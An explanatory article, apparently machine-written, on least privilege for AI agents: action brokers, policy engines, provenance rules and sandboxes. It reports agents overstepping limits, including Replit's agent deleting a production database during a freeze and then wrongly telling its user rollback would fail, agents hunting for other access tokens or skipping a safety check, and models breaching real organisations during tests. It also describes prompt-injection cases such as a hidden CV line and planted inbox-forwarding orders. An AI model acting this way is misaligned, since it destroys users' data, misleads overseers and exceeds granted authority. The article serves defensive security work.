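# Least privilege and sandboxing for AI agents: typed action brokers, isolated analysis workers, and rootful versus rootless containers

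## What can go wrong when a model's output becomes an action, and what does least privilege ask for?

Least privilege is the rule that a program should have only the permissions it needs for its current job. Sandboxing means running a program inside a boundary that limits which files, devices and networks it can reach. Both are decades-old ideas in computer security that engineers now apply to AI agents, which are language models that run in a loop, call tools such as a command line or an email service, and act on the results. When a chatbot gives a wrong answer, nothing happens until a person acts on it, but an agent's wrong answer may be a command that ordinary software carries out on a real machine, often before anyone has read it.

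### The agent loop

An agent consists of a model and a harness, the ordinary software that passes the model its inputs and carries out its requests. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the two interact in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt containing standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's message. The model returns either a final reply to the user or a tool call, which is a request that the harness run a named function with given arguments. If it returns a tool call, the harness runs the function, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model returns a final reply. For example, if a user wants a diagram added to a project's README file, the model may first request a shell command that prints the file. The harness runs the command and adds the file's text to the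 prompt. One user message can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

A model can affect the world only through the harness or the tools behind it, so ordinary software can inspect each request and refuse it. Designers don't always apply these checks equally to every tool. Bolin notes that Codex's built-in sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex supplies, and that tools a user connects from outside servers must enforce their own limits. The loop is also vulnerable because tool output goes into the same prompt as the user's instructions, so a file or web page can influence the model's next tool call.

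How much damage a shell command can do depends on the operating system. The kernel is the core of the operating system. It controls the hardware and grants or denies every request for files, memory or the network. A process is a running program, with its own memory and the permissions of a particular user. Root is the user on Linux and similar systems whom the kernel exempts from nearly all permission checks. A container is a group of processes that have a restricted view of a machine but share its kernel. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. A process normally inherits the permissions of whoever started it, so without a sandbox a coding agent on a developer's laptop can read and delete whatever the developer can.

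### Three causes of a harmful action

Some harmful actions result from ordinary mistakes rather than attacks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a post about the company's coding agent, gives examples adapted from an internal incident log. In one, a user wrote "cancel my job" without specifying which job. The agent looked through the jobs on a computing cluster, guessed that the user meant the one with the most similar name, and tried to delete it, although it might have belonged to someone else.

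In prompt injection, an attacker writes text into material the agent reads to make the agent follow the attacker's instructions. David C's article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application. SQL injection is a similar attack, in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Security engineers solved it with parameterised queries, which pass the user's text to the database separately from the command, so that the database never treats the text as a command. Language models have no such separation, because a prompt is a single sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and the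 model predicts the next token from all of them. David C therefore thinks developers may never be able to fix prompt injection fully, and advises them to limit its likelihood and impact.

A developer also cannot have the agent ignore every instruction it comes across, because useful agents depend on such instructions, as Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*. An agent cannot learn to use a tool unless the tool's documentation changes its behaviour. An agent asked to summarise one entry in a bug tracker may find that the entry depends on another, and that it would be better to summarise both. They argue that whether an agent should follow a new instruction depends on where the instruction came from and how far it changes the task. Current agents have little reliable information about an instruction's source.

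The remaining cause is a model that reaches its assigned goal by means nobody intended. One agent in Anthropic's examples hit an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. When another agent's deployment command failed a safety check, the agent reran it with the option that skips the check. Both actions served the user's goal. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Associated Press, 2026) covers a more serious case, in which models working on security exercises broke into real organisations' systems. Moyo (2026), in *Claude AI breaches three firms during tests*, reports that a misconfiguration had left internet access open in environments that the models' instructions described as sealed.

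Anthropic's list also includes a model that pursues its own goal, which the company wrote it had not yet seen in practice.

Different causes call for different improvements. A filter that detects planted instructions does nothing about a bad guess, and a carefully worded request offers no protection against an attacker who writes the next document the agent opens. But the cause matters much less at the moment of the tool call. Software that blocks the deletion of another user's job works whether the request came from a guess, an attacker or too much initiative, and nobody has to work out which. Anthropic also concludes from its list that the defence is to block the action, whatever the cause.

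### The classical principles

Researchers worked out rules for limiting programs long before AI agents existed. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) set out eight design principles for systems that several people share, and three of these principles apply most directly to agents.

Least privilege means, in Saltzer and Schroeder's words, that a program should run with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". An agent that has to summarise a report should be able to read that report but not send email or delete files. Saltzer and Schroeder valued the rule mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. It also shortens the investigation afterwards, since fewer programs could have misused any given permission.

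Complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object. For an agent, this means that after a user approves one deletion, the system should still check the next. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because permissions may have changed since. The checker must also be reliable. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that if a language model does the checking and correctly refuses 99% of unauthorised requests, an attacker can search for the 1% it allows. This is a reason to put the check in ordinary software, which gives the same answer every time.

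Under fail-safe defaults, the system refuses access unless a rule grants it, so an agent cannot use a tool that nobody has listed for the current task. This makes mistakes in the rules easier to notice. If someone leaves a needed action off a list of permitted actions, legitimate work stops and they soon hear about it, whereas an omission from a list of forbidden actions may go unnoticed until it causes damage.

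These principles govern how much authority to grant. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes what can happen when a program uses authority it holds for one purpose to do something else. The program was a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Staff had given it standing permission to write to files in a system directory so that it could record usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler had permission to write to that file, so the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

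The code that wrote the output had been correct when its programmers wrote it. Hardy argued that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own licence, and could not specify which to use for a particular file. Tymshare's engineers added a command for switching between the two, but soon found that some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred to replace file names with capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify a file and grant the right to use it. A user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and could not direct the output to the billing file without a capability for it.

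The compiler's licence is an example of ambient authority, which is permission that a program always holds, whether or not its current task needs it. Agents often have a lot of it. If an email agent has standing access to its owner's whole mailbox, a stranger can send it a message with instructions to forward last year's invoices, and the agent would do so on the owner's authority. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies because they do not separate instructions from data, and engineers have no repair for this comparable to the one available for Hardy's compiler. The practical advice is to assume the worst case, in which a successful injection gives the attacker direct use of every tool the agent has.

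### Why fixed permissions fit agents badly

Applying least privilege to a program requires knowing what the program needs. This is feasible for a conventional program such as a phone app, which does a fixed set of things. Its developer selects from a list of permissions that the operating system defines, and an analyst can read the code to check whether the app needs each one. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that this procedure doesn't work for agents, because the same model can in effect compose and carry out any program. There is therefore no fixed code to analyse, and the only specification is whatever the user has just typed.

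Their example is a browser agent working in GitLab, a service where programmers store code and track problems. The user asks it to post a comment on issue 745 saying that the work is done. Least privilege here means that the agent may open issue 745 and write in the comment box, but may touch nothing else in GitLab or in the user's browser session. Nobody could have written that policy before the user made the request. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent still has to read the page but no longer has to write on it, so its permissions should change. But its context now contains text from the page, which an outsider may have written, and a new policy based on that context could be influenced by the outsider. Clearing the context first is secure, but it discards material that the agent could have used.

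Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) reach a similar view in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*. They argue that hand-written access rules soon become inadequate because an agent's plans change as new facts arrive. They propose creating a new, short-lived agent for each task and giving it only the data the task requires. Saltzer and Schroeder had long before described changing permissions in a running system as "a severe complication", and an agent may need such a change with every new request.

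Still, the argument applies mainly to fine-grained permissions. Some limits hold for every task an agent is likely to receive. A coding agent working on an unfinished app doesn't need to delete live customer data, whatever its user asks for next, so an engineer can block such deletions in advance.

### The Replit deletion

No such limit was in place in July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with the coding agent of Replit, an online programming platform. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted the app's production database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, during a "code and action freeze" that was supposed to prevent any change to live systems. The agent then told Lemkin that rolling the database back would not restore the data. That was wrong, and he recovered the data himself.

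By SaaStr's own account, the deletion was possible because a single database served both development and live use, and the agent had direct access to it. The freeze consisted of instructions to the agent, including eleven warnings in capital letters, and SaaStr says the platform had no way to enforce a freeze. Saltzer and Schroeder distinguished protection from features that, like these instructions, merely help to prevent mistakes. They warned against claiming that a system with only such features provides any security. An instruction in a prompt may well make a deletion less likely, but the database will still carry it out if the agent requests it.

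A stronger sandbox would not have helped. Even if the agent's code had run in its own virtual machine with no flaw in the boundary, the machine would have needed a working connection to the database, because the agent was developing an app that used it. The command to delete would have travelled over that connection like any other query. Lemkin had told the agent not to take this action, but he and Replit had given it access that allowed it to do so. A sandbox stops code from reaching what lies outside it, but does not prevent the misuse of something the operator has deliberately made accessible.

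Most of the details come from Lemkin and his company, and the agent's later statement that it had panicked is generated text, which is poor evidence of why it acted. But Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged that the agent had deleted production data and wrote that this "should never be possible". Replit responded by separating development databases from production ones. According to its current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database and reads it through a read-only copy, so it can still inspect live data to find a fault but cannot delete it directly. The agent's changes could still remove live data when a user publishes an app, because publishing applies its changes to the structure of the development database to the live one. Replit therefore flags any changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval.

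Other operators have apparently had to learn this separately. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and wiped a finished season.

### Three layers

Replit's remedy limits what the agent may request. An action broker is a more general way to do this. It is a trusted component with no AI in it that accepts only requests of a fixed form and checks each one against a policy.

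A designer can also give untrusted material, such as a CV, a web page or a stranger's email, to an analysis worker, which is a disposable process or agent with few or no privileges. An attacker who plants an instruction in that material then has little to misuse.

The last layer is what running code can reach. Containers, virtual machines, and controls on the network and stored credentials limit this. The layer matters most for agents that write and run their own programs, because a single permitted shell command can use everything available to the process that runs it. The agent that searched for access tokens after an authentication error could find only tokens that someone had left accessible to it.

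## How does a typed action broker decide whether an action may run?

A typed action broker sits between an agent and the systems the agent can change. The agent requests an action by name and fills in a few fields, and the broker itself performs the action if the policy allows it. "Typed" means that each field has a declared kind and range of value, such as a whole number from 1 to 50.

A typed action broker goes by several names. Bhattarai and Vu (2026) call it Command Gate in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*. *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced AWS's commercial version, which combines a gateway with a policy engine. Brightwave, which builds research agents, calls it a "host broker" in *Giving a Cloud Agent Hands on Your Machine*. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) reviews half a dozen research systems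 that put similar checks close to the tool call.

### The path of one request

For example, a shop might let its support agent call `refund_order(order_id, amount)` for refunds of up to $50 per call and $200 per task. A customer writes that a parcel arrived damaged, and the model proposes a $50 refund for order 1001.

The model has to structure this proposal as an action name and two labelled values. According to an article from the technology publisher O'Reilly, if the agent instead wrote a sentence such as "please refund the damaged parcel", only another language model could interpret it, and an attacker might mislead that model too. The agent's model may still extract an amount from the customer's free-text message, but the broker checks that amount against the shop's records of the order.

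The broker parses the request against a schema, a machine-readable description of the permitted fields and values. Here the schema would require an order number in the shop's format and an amount above zero and no higher than 50. Without the lower limit, a "refund" of minus 50 could reduce the running total and make room for another payment. The broker should also refuse any field that the schema doesn't list, because the payment service behind it may act on a field that the broker doesn't recognize. Many agents connect to tools through an open standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). MCP schemas can accept extra fields unless their author forbids them. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends forbidding them explicitly for tools that take no arguments.

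The same order may be written as "1001" or "#1001", and the same file may have several paths. The broker converts each to a standard form, applies its rules to that form and sends the same form onward. According to Anthropic's documentation, some Claude Code rules skip this step and compare a field with the literal text the model sent, so a rule that names a model by its short alias doesn't match that model's full identifier. For files, the broker must also follow links, since a link inside a permitted folder may point outside it.

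Next, the broker links the request to a user and a task. Both identities have to come from a source the model can't write to, such as a signed login token, because a planted instruction could otherwise change them. Knowing an order number shouldn't be enough to act on the order. MCP's specification applies this rule to references that a server issues, such as a shopping basket's identifier: "a handle is a name, not a capability". The server should therefore check on every call that the caller may use the basket. In the refund example, the broker checks that order 1001 belongs to the customer whose complaint opened the task. Hardy's compiler went wrong because a user could get the billing file overwritten just by naming it.

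The broker now evaluates the policy. In Bhattarai and Vu's design, a function takes the action, its values and the context and returns "allow" or "deny". They require this function to be ordinary deterministic code, so that text in a customer's message can change what the model proposes but not how the function treats the proposal. AWS's gateway uses the policy language Cedar, which denies a request unless a rule permits it and no rule forbids it. *Agentao* (2026) describes a harness with similar controls and a third outcome, in which the software asks a person. The harness runs fixed safety checks before the ordinary rules, so that a broad permission cannot switch them off.

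A policy can still contain simple mistakes. In the refund tool example in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, the stated requirement is a refund of 500 dollars or less, but the rule below it tests for less than 500, so it would refuse a refund of exactly 500. This error is harmless, but the same mistake in a prohibition could allow an action that should be blocked.

If the policy requires human approval, the broker stores the request and waits. The approval should cover the exact values in the request, since someone who approved 50 dollars for order 1001 hasn't approved anything for order 1002. Brightwave keeps pending approvals on its server, so they survive a restart or a user closing the laptop for three hours, though they eventually expire. The server also enforces the decision, because a faulty or tampered app on the user's machine could otherwise skip the approval step.

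Once the policy and any approver have allowed the refund, the broker calls the payment service with a credential that the agent never holds. It attaches an idempotency key, a unique label that lets the service recognise a repeated request. If the connection fails after the payment but before the reply, the broker can try again without paying the customer twice.

The broker also needs to check the reply, because the harness will add it to the model's prompt. A payment record may include card details or a note containing an instruction planted by a stranger. The broker can limit the reply to the refund's number, amount and status. MCP lets a tool declare a schema for its results, and clients should check the results against it, but a free-text field can still carry an injection.

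The broker also keeps a log of who requested what, which permission applied and what happened. Brightwave's broker records each planned change before making it, and makes no change if it can't save the record. Every change therefore has an entry, even if a crash prevents the broker from recording the outcome. The log contains no file contents and only partial file paths, because a list of the private files someone has used is itself sensitive.

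### Why the broker must keep a running total

Suppose the agent requests five refunds of 50 dollars in one task. The broker allows a refund only if it is at most 50 dollars and would keep the total refunded at or below 200 dollars. The first four refunds bring the total to 200. The fifth request has the same form and is within the single-call limit, but the broker refuses it because it would raise the total to 250. A broker that checked each call separately would allow any number of these refunds.

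This second condition requires information that isn't in the request. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, the ordinary rules in its gateway can use the caller's identity and the inputs of the current call, but not earlier calls. AWS also offers temporal policies, which can use earlier calls in the same session. In an example from AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation*, a customer may make three bank transfers per session, and the gateway refuses a fourth even though it is for only 50 dollars.

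The customer's application chooses the session identifier, and a new identifier restarts the count from zero. An agent that could choose its own identifier could reset its allowance at any time, so the harness or the broker has to set the task identifier. A shop may also want a daily limit that spans several tasks. The current version of MCP has no sessions in which to keep the count, so the broker has to store the total elsewhere.

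Two requests that arrive together can exceed a limit even if the broker stores a running total. With 150 dollars already refunded, the broker can read 150 for both requests and approve another 50 for each, which takes the total to 250. Peng and Wu (2026) call this stale authorisation in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*. They tested it with 256 competing transfers and a budget that had room for 50. When the software checked the budget and made the transfer as separate steps, about 80 transfers went through. Versions that kept the two steps together, by locking the budget or reserving part of it, allowed exactly 50. The transfers came from a script rather than from agents, but the race doesn't depend on what generates the requests.

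To reserve money, the broker deducts the amount from the allowance before it contacts the payment service. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a system that reserves computing resources in the same way. The system releases a reservation if the operation definitely never started. If the outcome is unclear and it has no better measurement, it counts the maximum as used. Some deployed software counts spending only afterwards. *Token Budgets* (2026) tested spending limits in LiteLLM, a gateway for calls to language models, which gets the cost of a call when the call returns and so can refuse only the next one. A refund broker built this way would pay the refund that exceeded the limit.

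### Why filtering shell commands is weaker

Many coding agents have a tool with a single text field that accepts any shell command. A developer can try to control it with patterns, for example by allowing commands that begin with certain words. But a shell fills in variables, expands wildcards, inserts the output of other commands and may split one line into several commands. Each program then interprets its own options and may read a configuration file. A string's effect can therefore depend on the directory it runs in, and there can be many ways to write a command that does the same thing.

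Anthropic's documentation calls patterns that try to limit a command's arguments "fragile". For example, a rule meant to let the download program curl fetch pages only from GitHub fails to match legitimate requests that use an HTTPS address or put an option before the address. Rules that block commands can also miss ones they should stop. A rule against commands that begin with "git push" misses a push with an option between the two words, and the documentation warns that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program".

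Lists of permitted commands grant more authority than intended because many everyday programs can start other programs. A developer who allows every git command also allows an option that makes git run a program of the caller's choice. The file-search program find can delete the files it finds. Tools that prepare a development environment will run whatever command follows their name, so allowing the tool allows every command. Claude Code handles many of these cases individually. It splits compound commands and requires permission for each part, and it asks the user about find's dangerous options and about commands it can't parse. This presumably catches many dangerous commands, but it relies on the vendor knowing what each program can do.

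Lecture slides from UT Austin add that such rules apply to the tool call but do not restrict the processes it starts. The slides treat patterns of forbidden commands as protection against accidents. This is useful because many harmful actions are accidents, but an attacker can keep rewording a command to find a version the patterns miss.

A request for `refund_order` doesn't go through this kind of interpretation, provided the broker passes the values as data and doesn't paste them into a shell or database command. But somebody has to write every action in advance. This is practical for customer support, where the list is short. A coding agent has to run tests and programs it has just written, and no one can define a typed action for each.

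### Two brokers in detail

InfoQ's *Building a Least-Privilege AI Agent Gateway for Infrastructure Automation* describes a broker for cloud infrastructure changes, with published code. The agent can request only one action, applying a prepared plan of changes. The request includes the plan's file name, the target environment (development, staging or production) and the plan's hash, a fingerprint computed from the file's contents. The gateway checks these fields, takes the caller's identity from its login credentials and sends everything to Open Policy Agent, a general-purpose program that evaluates rules kept outside the application.

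Open Policy Agent refuses the request unless four conditions hold. The caller must have permission for that environment, the hash must belong to a registered plan, the file's name must not mark it as a plan to destroy infrastructure, and the time must fall within working hours. If all four hold, the gateway queues the job. A short-lived program called a runner collects it, creates a temporary area in the cluster, applies the changes and deletes the area. The article sets a target of under 100 milliseconds for the policy decision, because teams will bypass a slow gateway.

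InfoQ's article describes its code as a demonstration, and the printed version has gaps between steps. The gateway validates the agent's arguments but queues the originals instead of the validated copy, so extra fields would reach the queue unchecked unless the schema forbids them. The runner reads the job but applies whatever is in a fixed directory, without using the approved plan's path or hash. The article acknowledges that nothing binds the hash to what the runner executes, and suggests a catalogue of signed plans for larger deployments. The text also gives working hours in UTC, while the code uses New York time.

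Brightwave's broker runs on the user's own computer and gives a cloud agent limited access to files there, because the agent may need to read project files and save a finished document beside them. The broker has separate permissions for reading, importing and writing files, running shell commands and controlling an application, and each permission covers a particular folder or application. When a user picks a folder in the operating system's file dialog, the broker allows reading, importing and a limited form of writing there. It won't overwrite an existing file or follow a link out of the folder, so the worst a hijacked agent can do by writing is add an unwanted file. The broker blocks access to credential stores and system directories whatever the user chooses.

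The agent's requests and the user's permissions reach the broker through separate channels. The agent can't access the permissions channel, so it can ask for a folder but can't grant itself one. The desktop app must send a permission message only after a real click, but a compromised app might register a folder that nobody chose. Users can turn on automatic approval for routine steps, which Brightwave leaves off by default. Each action must still pass a deterministic check before it can be approved automatically.

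GitHub's agentic workflows divide the work differently, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. The agent's tool server can only read, a separate job with its own permissions performs any writes, and a gateway limits which tools the agent can find.

These descriptions are good evidence of how engineers design brokers, but they provide little evidence of how many attacks a broker stops. InfoQ's article suggests testing a broker with a valid request, an unauthorised caller and a destructive plan. Brightwave's post reports no tests.

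### What typing leaves open

A schema can check that a request has the right form, but not that anyone wants it carried out. If a planted instruction leads the agent to refund the wrong one of a customer's two orders, the request still passes the check because the order number is valid and the amount is within the limit. Bhattarai and Vu guarantee only that their gate stops actions the policy forbids, so a user with permission to send email can still send a harmful one.

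Checking where a value came from helps with this, because the same value can be harmless when a user supplies it and malicious when it comes from an email (*ActGov*, 2026). *ActGov*'s broker uses a language model to classify the origin of values, which brings back some of the uncertainty that deterministic checks are supposed to remove. *Trident* (2026) matches values to their permitted sources without a model. In its example, an agent's permission to pay a caterer accepts only an account number from the company's own vendor records, so an email with a different number can't redirect the money. A successful payment uses up the permission, so the agent can't pay twice. If no rule covers a call, the system asks the user. The scheme depends on accurate vendor records, and it can't check whether the caterer's bill is fair.

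Some typed actions are so broad that their types restrict very little. An action called run_command with one text field lets the agent run any shell command, and http_request can send any data anywhere if the agent chooses both the address and the content. MCP's specification includes an example tool, execute_sql, whose query field accepts any text, so its schema would accept a command that deletes a table as well as one that counts its rows. Replit's agent could have deleted the production database through such a tool with requests that matched the schema.

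A designer can often replace a broad action with several narrow ones, such as a fixed database query in which the agent supplies only a customer number. If the agent needs to run arbitrary commands, the broker can decide whether a command starts, but other software has to limit what the command does. Brightwave's broker runs shell commands in a separate process that has no network access and can write only to the permitted folder. If the operating system can't enforce these limits, the broker refuses to run the command.

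Actions that are acceptable individually may also be harmful in combination. A healthcare agent may need to read patients' charts and send notifications, but a notification sent after the agent reads a chart could disclose the chart's contents. AWS proposes a temporal policy that blocks outside messages for the rest of a session once the agent has read patient data. This policy also blocks harmless messages, and it applies only to calls that go through the gateway. Brightwave separates the routes for importing and writing files so that an agent can't combine them to move data from one folder to another.

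Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, recommend that an agent fix its plan before it reads any untrusted material and have only the tool it needs at each step, so that it can't, for instance, send email while adding up a bill. They acknowledge that a fixed plan doesn't protect the data that passes between steps. If the plan is to summarise a report from a website and email the summary to the chief executive, whoever controls the website can still get a malicious passage into the email. For this they suggest filtering the data and asking a person to approve risky steps.

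Waiting for human approval also gives the facts more time to change before the action runs. A manager may approve a purchase just as another agent spends the last of the budget. The broker can recheck the budget before it pays, but then it may have to reject a purchase that the manager has already approved. In one of Peng and Wu's experiments, competing transfers invalidated every waiting approval. Reserving the money kept all the approvals valid but slowed unrelated transfers. In the busiest test, with 64 teams, about 12% of unrelated transfers finished during a one-second wait for approval, compared with 18% under rechecking.

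A reservation protects only what the broker controls. If an employee issues refunds directly from the database, the broker's total will be wrong. Outside payment services usually can't take part in a database transaction, and Peng and Wu leave a protocol for such services to later work. Files have the same problem if someone can replace them after the check. A broker can prevent this by making its own copy of the file, checking the copy's hash and executing only that copy.

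The broker is itself privileged code that can reach systems the agent can't, and a fault in it may defeat a correct policy. Guan (2026), in *Enterprise MCP gateway security in practice with agentgateway*, describes three faults in an open-source gateway, all since fixed. One of them, which earlier research had also found in three other gateways, allowed values supplied by the agent to alter parts of the request outside their intended fields when the gateway passed it to the service behind it. The gateway now encodes these values and accepts only headers that the schema declares.

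Guan found another fault in rules that searched a request for forbidden content. The gateway applied these rules to only the beginning of a long request but forwarded all of it. It now provides the content to such a rule only when all of it can be checked. But a rule that forbids something blocks nothing if it can't run, so the gateway's documentation recommends rules that must succeed before a request may pass. Saltzer and Schroeder advised this kind of fail-safe default.

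The remaining fault, rated 8.1 out of 10 for severity, let a client open a session with a restricted service and continue it through a more permissive route. The gateway applied the permissive route's policy but still sent the calls to the restricted service. Version 1.4.0 records each session's service and blocks the session from continuing on a route to a different one.

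## Who writes the policy, and what do enforced policies prevent and cost?

Even a broker with no faults enforces whatever policy its operator supplies. A shop's owner can set a few limits for a refund agent and leave them alone, but a general assistant's permissions have to change with each request. Researchers have built several systems to handle this, which differ in who writes the rules and how much information a rule can use, from the arguments of one tool call to everything the agent has read.

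### Rules on a single tool call

The simplest rules use only a tool's name and arguments. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email. The list says to summarise the user's recent emails and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. One of those emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. By then the policy has four rules, which let the agent search for the original email, read the 20 latest emails, look up the user's Slack name and send Slack messages to that name only. No rule permits sending email, so Progent blocks the agent's attempt to forward the inbox. It also returns an explanation and a reminder of the user's task, and the agent goes on to post the summary.

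Progent applies prohibitions before permissions and refuses any call that no rule covers. *AgentSpec* (2025) describes a similar language in which each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, when an agent starts a payment (the trigger) above a set amount (the condition), the software asks the user to confirm it (the response). *AgentSpec* applies such rules to agents that run code, to robots and to self-driving cars. A rule can also make the agent re-examine its own action, but this is a weaker safeguard because it relies on the model that may have made the mistake.

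These rules need tool calls that identify the action being taken. A browser agent acts through clicks and keystrokes, and nobody can usefully write "may comment on issue 745 only" as a rule about mouse positions. Christodorescu and colleagues point to ceLLMate, a sandbox that applies its rules to the messages the browser sends to the website. Clicking "post comment" sends a different message from clicking "delete project", whatever the page looks like.

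Rules that check one call at a time also don't account for what the agent did earlier, so they can't distinguish an email that summarises a public document from one that contains a confidential file.

### Policies that a model writes for each task

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) proposes having a language model write a new policy for each request. The paper's system, Conseca, gives the model the user's request, the documentation of the available tools and some trusted background information. The model returns a set of rules, each with a reason in plain English, and ordinary code enforces them. For the request "Get unread emails related to work and respond to any that are urgent", the rules forbid deleting anything and allow the agent to send email only from the user's account, only to work addresses and only with "urgent" in the subject line.

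The model that writes the policy isn't given email bodies or file contents, because an attacker may have written them. The agent still reads everything. Withholding this text from the model protects the policy from injection, but the model must then write the policy without information the agent will find later. If the user asks the agent to do whatever a manager's email requests, the model has to predict which permissions the agent will need without seeing the request.

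Progent also has a model write the initial policy, but lets the policy change during the task. In the Slack example, the agent can't know that it needs Slack until it has read the to-do list. However, a legitimate reason for more permissions reaches the agent by the same route as an attack, so Shi and colleagues update the policy in stages. After each tool call, a model that hasn't seen the result decides whether a call of that kind could justify a change. If so, the model reads the result and proposes a new policy. An SMT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, then compares the new policy with the old one.

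Progent applies a policy change automatically only when the new policy allows no tool call that the old one refused. Formally, A(P′) ⊆ A(P), where P is the old policy, P′ is the new one, and A gives the set of calls a policy allows. Limiting Slack messages to the user's own name passes this test. Adding permission to send email fails it, so that change needs approval. The set of permitted calls therefore can't grow unless someone agrees, a property that Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement. Christodorescu and colleagues had asked for policy languages that support this kind of check, in which software can work out how a new rule changes an agent's overall authority.

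*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that a malicious tool result could lead Progent's update mechanism to loosen the policy. With the solver in place, such a result can at most produce a request for more permissions, so the protection depends on whoever answers that request.

### Rules about where data came from

Some systems record what the agent has read and apply rules to that record. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) write such rules in Datalog, a logic language developed for querying databases. Their main example blocks an email to an outside address if both untrusted material and confidential material may have influenced it. Influence passes along a chain, so if a web page affected a note and the note affected an email, the page counts as an influence on the email.

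Their example involves a supplier's document, but a web page works the same way. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a supplier's page:

1. The agent fetches the page. The monitoring software, called FORGE, records the text as an event and labels it untrusted.
2. Hidden text on the page tells the agent to send an internal file to an outside address. The agent obeys and opens the file, and FORGE records the contents as confidential.
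3. The agent requests an email to the outside address. FORGE holds the request and traces back through its record. The model had both the page and the file in its prompt when it made the request, so the email inherits both labels.
4. The recipient is outside the company and both labels are present, so FORGE blocks the email before it leaves.

This process does not depend on detecting that the hidden text is an attack. If the agent had read only the web page, the same rule would have let it email a summary to anyone.

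FORGE can't trace which words in a prompt affected the model's decision, so it treats everything in the prompt as a possible influence. Once the agent has read both the page and the file, the rule blocks even an outside email containing only "thank you". *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys this kind of record-keeping, which it calls execution provenance, and points out another limit, which is that a record can show that a document influenced a decision without showing that the document justified it.

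Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, adapt mandatory access control, in which an administrator sets rules that programs cannot change. In their system, SEAgent, each tool has fixed labels for what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive it is, and how private and trustworthy its output is. Agents and databases also have labels. One rule blocks any path from unfiltered external content to a tool that writes or executes something of moderate or high sensitivity. Because the rules refer to labels rather than tool names, an administrator who adds a tool must label it but needn't write new rules.

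The labels also cover requests that one agent passes to another. In one case, a user installs a web search agent from an outside developer, whose hidden instructions tell it to ask the household's smart-lock agent to open the front door. The lock agent has permission to do so and, without SEAgent, complies. This is Hardy's confused deputy problem, with the lock agent in the compiler's place. SEAgent traces the request back to the unverified search agent and blocks it.

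Unlike Progent, SEAgent allows any action that no rule matches, so it lacks the fail-safe default that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended. If someone labels a dangerous tool as low in sensitivity, SEAgent allows its calls.

### Narrowing authority as the task proceeds

All these systems check a call after the model has requested it. In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, Iyer and Babu (2026) instead hide tools from the model until it needs them. Someone first writes a contract for each tool, stating what must be true before it runs, what it changes, how risky it is and what authorisation it requires. At each step, software searches for a path from the current state to the user's goal, preferring paths with less risky tools, and offers the model only the next tools on that path. An agent summarising an email is never offered the tool for sending one, while an agent writing a reply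 is offered it only after a trusted step has confirmed the recipient. If no trusted step can supply the authorisation, the software offers no risky tool and requests outside help.

Iyer and Babu's defence requires that attacker-controlled text can never set the fact "the recipient is confirmed". When they tested it with text that could set this fact, the defence performed no better than the method they compared it with. It also doesn't stop an agent from misusing a tool it has legitimately received, such as by putting the wrong text in an authorised email.

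The opposite problem is a permission that outlives its purpose. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a coding agent that has to add a timeout setting to one file and carry it through to a second, which it needs for only part of the job. The paper's system, PORTICO, starts with a written contract that lists the files available from the beginning, the extra files the agent may request and the events that end each extra permission. When the agent asks for the second file, PORTICO issues a temporary handle, much like one of Hardy's capabilities. When the relevant tests pass, PORTICO withdraws the handle and rejects any later attempt to use it. PORTICO must have launched those tests itself, and it doesn't accept the agent's word that the work is finished. Withdrawal affects only later access, so the agent may still retain what it read.

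A broker that refuses every forbidden call gives the same protection as hiding the tool, so hiding it too may add nothing. Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that showed the agent all the options but applied the same checks. Neither version let a forbidden action through, which suggests that the checks provide the protection. In one set of 20 runs, the agent made fewer forbidden requests when it saw fewer options (67, against 84 when it saw them all), but a smaller set of runs showed the reverse (48 against 39).

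### What the experiments found

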